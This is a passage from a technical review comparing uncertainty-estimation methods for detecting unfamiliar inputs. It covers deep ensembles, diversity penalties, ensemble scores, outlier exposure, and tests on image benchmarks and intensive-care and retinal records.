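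With ten members, the predictions of these heads varied about twice as much as those of ten separately trained networks, but the heads were no better at detecting unfamiliar images. Their AUROC was 93.1% on the unseen digits and 97.8% on clothing, compared with 93.7% and 99.2% for the separate networks. The penalty greatly improves an ensemble that uses little compute, but these results give no reason to prefer that ensemble to a full one when there is enough compute for both.

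*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* describes a related approach, the repulsive ensemble, which penalises members for making similar predictions on a chosen set of inputs. The members can be complete networks or heads on one network. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists MOD and repulsive methods among the ways to make heads differ, and calls this an active area of research.

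### The cost of forced disagreement

Rewarding disagreement too strongly harms both detection and prediction. When Gillis and colleagues raised the weight of their penalty from 0.5 to 4 on a network trained on CIFAR-10, the heads kept growing more diverse, but AUROC fell from 86% to 77% on near images and from 91% to 83% on far ones. Jain and colleagues found that a large γ fairly consistently worsened the loss on familiar data.

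*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest evidence of harm, from 574 ensembles trained using four ways of encouraging or discouraging diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. But it made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks less accurate and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, encouraging diversity most strongly lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

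Abe and colleagues attribute the difference between large and small networks to how often the ensemble members are already right. Suppose four networks each assign the correct class a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.01. If the reward for disagreement pushes one of them down to 50%, the average probability drops to 87% and the loss rises to 0.14. Making confident, correct members disagree cannot improve their average. Most predictions by large networks are confident and correct, whereas small networks make more mistakes that a differing member can offset.

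These experiments rewarded diversity on the training images themselves, which MOD and the method of Țifrea and colleagues are designed to avoid. They also measured prediction quality, not the rejection of unfamiliar inputs. They are therefore stronger evidence against rewarding disagreement on training images than against rewarding it in general. Abe and colleagues note that published gains for large networks come from methods that use additional training data.

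Accuracy can understate the damage to a model that abstains. If the reward leads one of the five members to misread a familiar digit, the other four still give the right answer and accuracy doesn't change. But the entropy rises to 0.50, so with a threshold of 0.3 the ensemble declines a digit it had read correctly.

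## Larger images and hospital records

Photographs are a harder test than handwritten digits because they vary much more. Patient records are also harder, because a record from an unfamiliar kind of patient does not stand out the way a picture of a shoe does among pictures of digits.

### Ensembles on photographs

*probly*, a software package with an accompanying benchmark from November 2026, compares more than twenty uncertainty methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the near test sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from classes that closely resemble the familiar ones, and NINCO, with 5,879 pictures that people inspected individually to make sure they show no familiar class. The far sets are textures and iNaturalist's plants and animals. For CIFAR-10, the near set is CIFAR-100, and the far sets are digits, house numbers, textures and places.

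The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 77.7 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 78.8 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
| Deep ensemble, scored by disagreement | 78.3 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Same ensemble, credal score | 80.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.2 |
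| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 68.1 | 79.8 | 89.9 | 93.5 |
| Evidential network | 73.5 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Posterior network | 54.7 | 56.4 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The ensemble has ten members. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw class scores by one constant, chosen to fit held-out familiar images. Deep deterministic uncertainty, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, uses a single network and estimates how dense the training data are around an image's internal features. A posterior network is an evidential network that bases its evidence on an estimated density.

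On CIFAR-10, the ensemble removed 23% of the single network's ranking errors on near images and 18% on far ones. This is similar to the benefit of Meinke and Hein's digit ensemble, which removed about a quarter of the errors on letters. On ImageNet, the ensemble removed 19% of the errors on far images but only 3% on near ones. Temperature scaling, which needs just one network, did slightly better than the ensemble on the near images.

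The starting weights may be one reason. The CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, while the ImageNet networks started from published weights already trained on ImageNet. If all ten members started from the same weights, they probably differed less than members of a deep ensemble are meant to.

A related experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* also suggests that pretraining matters. Replacing some training labels with random ones should raise aleatoric uncertainty without changing epistemic uncertainty. In Bayesian networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty changed by less than 0.05% for every 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. When the researchers froze a pretrained network and trained only a Bayesian last layer, it changed by 0.7% to 2% for the same rise. Freezing a network restricts it more than fine-tuning does, so this result is only loosely comparable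 with that of the ImageNet ensemble.

The near and far averages also hide large differences between test sets. The ensemble scored 72% on SSB-hard and 85% on NINCO, both near sets. It scored 82% on textures and 81% on iNaturalist, both far sets, so NINCO was easier for it than either far set.

Ensembles take much more computation to train. On ImageNet, a single network took about 3 hours and an ensemble about 25. The extra computation only slightly improved abstention on difficult familiar pictures. Averaged over rejection rates from zero to almost one, accuracy on the remaining pictures was 92.7% for the single network and 93.5% for the ensemble.

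### Choosing the score

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, from December 2025, compares three ways to measure disagreement within an ensemble, each derived from a different loss function. The logarithmic loss gives mutual information, the entropy-based measure. The squared loss gives the average squared distance between the members' probabilities and their mean. The zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top class is right, gives a measure that is zero whenever all members rank the same class first.

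Suppose two members favour the same class, one with a probability of 60% and the other with 99%, and a single other class gets the rest. Mutual information is 0.14 and the squared measure is 0.08. The zero-one measure is 0 because both members favour the same class, even though one is almost certain and the other is close to guessing.

The *probly* benchmark confirms the paper's finding that mutual information is the best of the three for detection, and includes figures for the same deep ensembles under each measure:

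| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Squared | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 90.1% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 94.8% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet and SSB-hard | 71.7% | 70.5% | 66.3% |
| ImageNet and NINCO | 84.9% | 78.7% | 78.0% |

The two studies share three researchers, so they are not fully independent, but the effect is large. The CIFAR-10 ensemble, when scored by the zero-one measure, did worse against CIFAR-100 than a single ordinary network, which reached 87.2%.

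The credal score in the earlier table can outperform mutual information without further training. It builds a set of plausible class probabilities from the ten members' predictions, then takes the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in that set. On near ImageNet pictures, switching from mutual information to the credal score raised AUROC by 1.7 points, nearly three times the gain from moving from one network to ten.

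The best score also depends on the task. For deciding when to abstain on familiar inputs, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* recommends using total uncertainty, which includes aleatoric uncertainty, and choosing a measure of it that matches the loss the user cares about. A hospital that wants one threshold to catch both ambiguous and unfamiliar patients therefore has to compromise.

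*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey from July 2026, calls deep ensembles the "gold standard". It also gives top detection ratings to some single networks that measure distance from the training data, including deep deterministic uncertainty. The CIFAR-10 results support both judgements. But on near ImageNet pictures, deep deterministic uncertainty scored almost ten points below an ordinary network, and the posterior network, which also relies on a density, was barely better than guessing. Both results are a warning for any method that depends on recognising rare inputs, including the uniform acceptance penalty.

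### Ensembles and outlier exposure under one protocol

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested ensembles and outlier exposure under one protocol and controlled which extra images were available:

| | Small photographs | Large photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar training images | 18,000, from 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 250,000, from 200 ImageNet classes |
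| Extra images for outlier exposure | 79,000 | 492,500 |
| Extra images for the ensemble | None | None |
| Near test images | The other 60 CIFAR-100 classes | 200 related ImageNet classes |
| Far test images | Indoor and outdoor scenes, house numbers, textures, noise | Food, assorted objects, places |

The ensemble used more computation because it had five networks and outlier exposure had one. But outlier exposure trained on two to four times as many outliers as familiar images.

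To keep the extra outlier images from overlapping with the test classes, Kim and colleagues compared class names in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They removed school buses, for example, because CIFAR-100 has a class for buses. In all, they dropped 42 of the 200 classes in the small-photograph collection.

They also corrected a popular test set. The usual small version of the LSUN scene dataset contains artificial noise from careless resizing, which a detector can pick up without recognising anything about the scene. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 98.2% for the Mahalanobis method with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. Using cleanly resized scenes and 40 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, Kim and colleagues measured 51.8%, which is close to guessing. The change of classes may explain part of the drop, but such a large drop casts doubt on many older results.

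The deep ensemble performed best overall in their comparison. This result needs careful interpretation because they count a familiar image as "unknown" if the network misclassifies it. The task is therefore to separate correct answers from everything else, including the network's own mistakes, near images and far images.

An ensemble can get the highest score on such a test without being the best at rejecting unfamiliar images. When a test pools several kinds of unknown input, its AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by their shares. Suppose an ensemble scores 90% on mistakes and 80% on unfamiliar images, while outlier exposure scores 80% and 85%. If half the unknown inputs are mistakes and half are unfamiliar images, the ensemble scores 85% overall and outlier exposure scores 82.5%.

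Kim and colleagues found that each method succeeded only on particular types of unknown input, and that popular methods for detecting unfamiliar images could make a network worse at flagging its own mistakes. They also write that the ensemble could do better on unfamiliar images. The benchmark is therefore good evidence for ensembles as a general safeguard, but it does not establish that they beat outlier exposure on either near or far images separately.

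Neither this benchmark nor *probly* includes the uniform acceptance penalty, and *probly* also leaves out outlier exposure. The closest evidence on photographs comes from CEDA, which, like the penalty, trains on random points. CEDA improved detection of house numbers but not of CIFAR-100 pictures. If the penalty behaves similarly, it would help with photographs very different from the training data but do little for similar ones. Nobody appears to have tested this on ImageNet.

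### Intensive care patients

Feng and colleagues tested the penalty on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care admissions with more than 40,000 patients. The inputs summarised measurements such as blood pressure, temperature and glucose over the first 48 hours. The networks predicted whether a patient would die in hospital and how long the stay would last.

Feng and colleagues trained networks on one of two age groups and tested them on both, so that the other group's patients were unfamiliar. They removed age from the inputs so that a network could not simply reject patients by age. Each run used about 3,900 training records. The models in this comparison appear to be single networks, so the results are evidence about the penalty but not about ensembling.

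The two versions of the paper hold out different age groups, and the 2019 preprint is inconsistent about which group it held out. Its main text and table caption describe training on patients up to forty, but its appendix describes holding out patients under forty. The results support the main text. Adding an outlier detector to the mortality model cut acceptance from 97% to 92% for younger patients and from 97% to 74% for older ones. A detector rejects more of the group it has not seen, so the older patients must have been the unfamiliar ones. In the 2023 revision, *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, the networks trained on patients over fifty, and those under fifty were unfamiliar.

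This switch changes the test considerably because the database contains newborns as well as patients aged 15 to 90. Newborns were in the training data in the preprint but in the unfamiliar group in the revision.

Here are the results for mortality, where lower loss is better:

| Version and method | Familiar: loss | Familiar: accepted | Unfamiliar: loss | Unfamiliar: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
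| **Preprint, over-40s unfamiliar** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 0.220 | 97.2% | 0.903 | 97.2% |
| Ordinary and outlier detector | 0.200 | 91.7% | 0.809 | 74.1% |
| Penalised | 0.113 | 96.7% | 0.467 | 96.6% |
| **Revision, under-50s unfamiliar** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 0.333 | 79.6% | 0.952 | 66.2% |
| Ordinary and outlier detector | 0.377 | 73.7% | 0.768 | 51.4% |
| Borrowing only | 0.338 | 81.1% | 0.689 | 54.7% |
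| Penalised | 0.338 | 80.9% | 0.478 | 42.4% |

### Why the loss matters more than abstaining

For images of shoes, a lower acceptance probability is always better, because every digit is a wrong answer. But a 49-year-old patient has a real outcome, is probably much like a 51-year-old, and may be easy to predict. Declining to make a prediction for such a patient loses a useful answer and takes up a clinician's time.

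The loss penalizes both accepting patients the model predicts badly and declining patients it predicts well. In the mortality task, declining has a loss of 0.5. If the model gives a patient a 95% chance of survival and the patient survives, the loss is only 0.05, so accepting was the better choice. If the patient dies, the loss is 3.0. A good model declines the patients whose outcomes it would predict badly and accepts the others, whatever their age.

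The preprint shows that acceptance can be misleading on its own. The outlier detector rejected a quarter of the unfamiliar patients, yet the loss stayed at 0.81. The table implies that the extra patients it rejected would have had an average loss of about 0.91, almost the same as those it kept, so the detector found unusual patients who were about as hard to predict as the rest.

The penalised model in the preprint accepted almost everyone in both groups and still halved the loss on the unfamiliar one. More likely than not, this was because training with the penalty made the predictions themselves less overconfident. Feng and colleagues suggest instead that the model had learned to distinguish easy outliers from difficult ones, but this is hard to reconcile with the figures. The model rejected only 3.4% of the unfamiliar patients. For those rejections alone to produce the improvement, the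 ordinary network would have needed an average loss of about 13 on those patients, which corresponds to giving their actual outcomes a probability of around two in a million.

In the revision, the penalised model abstained more on unfamiliar patients, accepting 42% of them, compared with 55% for the borrowing-only model and 66% for the ordinary model. This comparison is cleaner than the one on digits because all three models accepted about 80% of familiar patients. The penalised model also made better predictions for the unfamiliar patients it accepted. After subtracting the loss assigned to abstentions, the average loss per accepted patient is about 0.45 for the penalised model, 0.85 for the borrowing-only model and 1.18 for the ordinary model. Predicting a 50% chance of survival for every patient would have given a loss of 0.69.

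A model that declined to make predictions for any patient would have a loss of exactly 0.5. On the unfamiliar group, the penalised model's loss was 0.478, with a standard error of 0.032, so it did no better than declining everyone, within the margin of error. Every other method in the revision did clearly worse. The penalty prevented serious harm from overconfident predictions, but the model was of little use for patients under fifty.

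The detector's losses in the revision are somewhat suspect, as they were for digits. Rejecting another 5.9% of familiar patients can raise the loss by at most 0.029, but the reported rise is 0.044. Differences between training runs might explain the excess.

### Length of stay

For length of stay, the models predict an interval meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. The loss is a fifth of the interval's half-width plus the distance, if any, from the interval to the true value, both measured on a logarithmic scale. For an interval of 24 to 72 hours, the loss is 0.11 if the patient leaves within it and 0.80 if the patient stays 144 hours, twice the upper limit.

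| Version and method | Familiar: loss | Familiar: accepted | Unfamiliar: loss | Unfamiliar: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preprint, over-40s unfamiliar** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 0.263 | 89.2% | 0.250 | 91.2% |
| Ordinary and outlier detector | 0.257 | 85.0% | 0.240 | 74.7% |
| Penalised | 0.242 | 59.0% | 0.230 | 62.5% |
| **Revision, under-50s unfamiliar** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 0.208 | 99.5% | 0.367 | 99.0% |
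| Ordinary and outlier detector | 0.212 | 90.5% | 0.342 | 79.0% |
| Borrowing only | 0.208 | 97.6% | 0.364 | 94.4% |
| Penalised | 0.216 | 75.4% | 0.315 | 69.4% |

The penalised model again has the lowest loss on unfamiliar patients in both versions, but the case for it is weaker here. In the preprint, abstaining counted as a loss of 0.23, and no model had a lower loss than that in either group, so declining every patient would have been at least as good.

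In the revision, the penalised model rejected a quarter of the familiar patients, while the ordinary model rejected almost none. The penalised model's acceptance rate was only 6 percentage points lower for unfamiliar patients than for familiar ones, compared with 11 points for the outlier detector. Much of its rejection was therefore unrelated to whether patients were familiar. It also had a slightly higher loss on familiar patients than the other methods, although Feng and colleagues write that it outperformed them in both age groups.

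In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues trained the models on patients of all ages. The mortality model then accepted patients of every age with high probability, which suggests that it had been less likely to accept younger patients because it lacked data on them. The length-of-stay model still rejected many of the youngest patients. Feng and colleagues explain that stays in neonatal intensive care vary widely, so this uncertainty is aleatoric.

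That experiment also combined five models, each trained on a different four-fifths of the data. For accepted patients, the individual models' 80% intervals contained the true length of stay between 71% and 79% of the time. The combined model's intervals contained it 76% of the time, close to the average of the five. Combining the models avoided the risk of picking the worst one, but the combined intervals were still too narrow, like those of all five models.

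### Newborns and missed disease

*Not Just How Much, But Where* uses the same hospital database, but its unfamiliar inputs differ more clearly from the training data. The networks learned to predict mortality from about 40,000 intensive care records with 44 measurements each, and the unfamiliar inputs were 5,400 newborns.

Disagreement within a deep ensemble separated the newborns from the other patients with an AUROC of 75%. A Bayesian network reached 80% when disagreement was the score, but only 69% when the score was the largest predicted probability, so the choice of score again made a large difference.

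Newborns differ from adults in nearly every measurement, so an AUROC of 75% is disappointing. The score is low partly because the Bayesian network predicted a chance of death close to zero for newborns. With only two possible outcomes, the sampled networks can easily agree on such a prediction, and the detector relies on their disagreement. If most of those newborns did survive, the predictions would have a low loss even though the detector failed. The newborn test measures only whether a model detects that a patient is unfamiliar, while the experiments of Feng and colleagues measure whether accepting the patient does harm.

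The paper's own score divides the variance of each class probability by twice its mean and adds up the results. For two classes, it equals Jain and Bates's approximation to ensemble disagreement. With the Bayesian network, the score reached 81.5%, about one point above exact disagreement, but this gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. With the deep ensemble, the two scores reached 75.3% and 75.2%.

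The same paper also tests abstaining on familiar patients, using about 40,000 retinal photographs from people screened for diabetic eye disease. The dangerous error is telling someone with serious disease that they need no treatment. A Bayesian network accepted four-fifths of the photographs under each of several scores. Among the accepted patients with serious disease, it missed 44% when it abstained on low top probabilities, 40% when it abstained on high predictive entropy and 34% when it abstained on high disagreement. Scoring only the disagreement about the serious grades lowered the figure to 30%.
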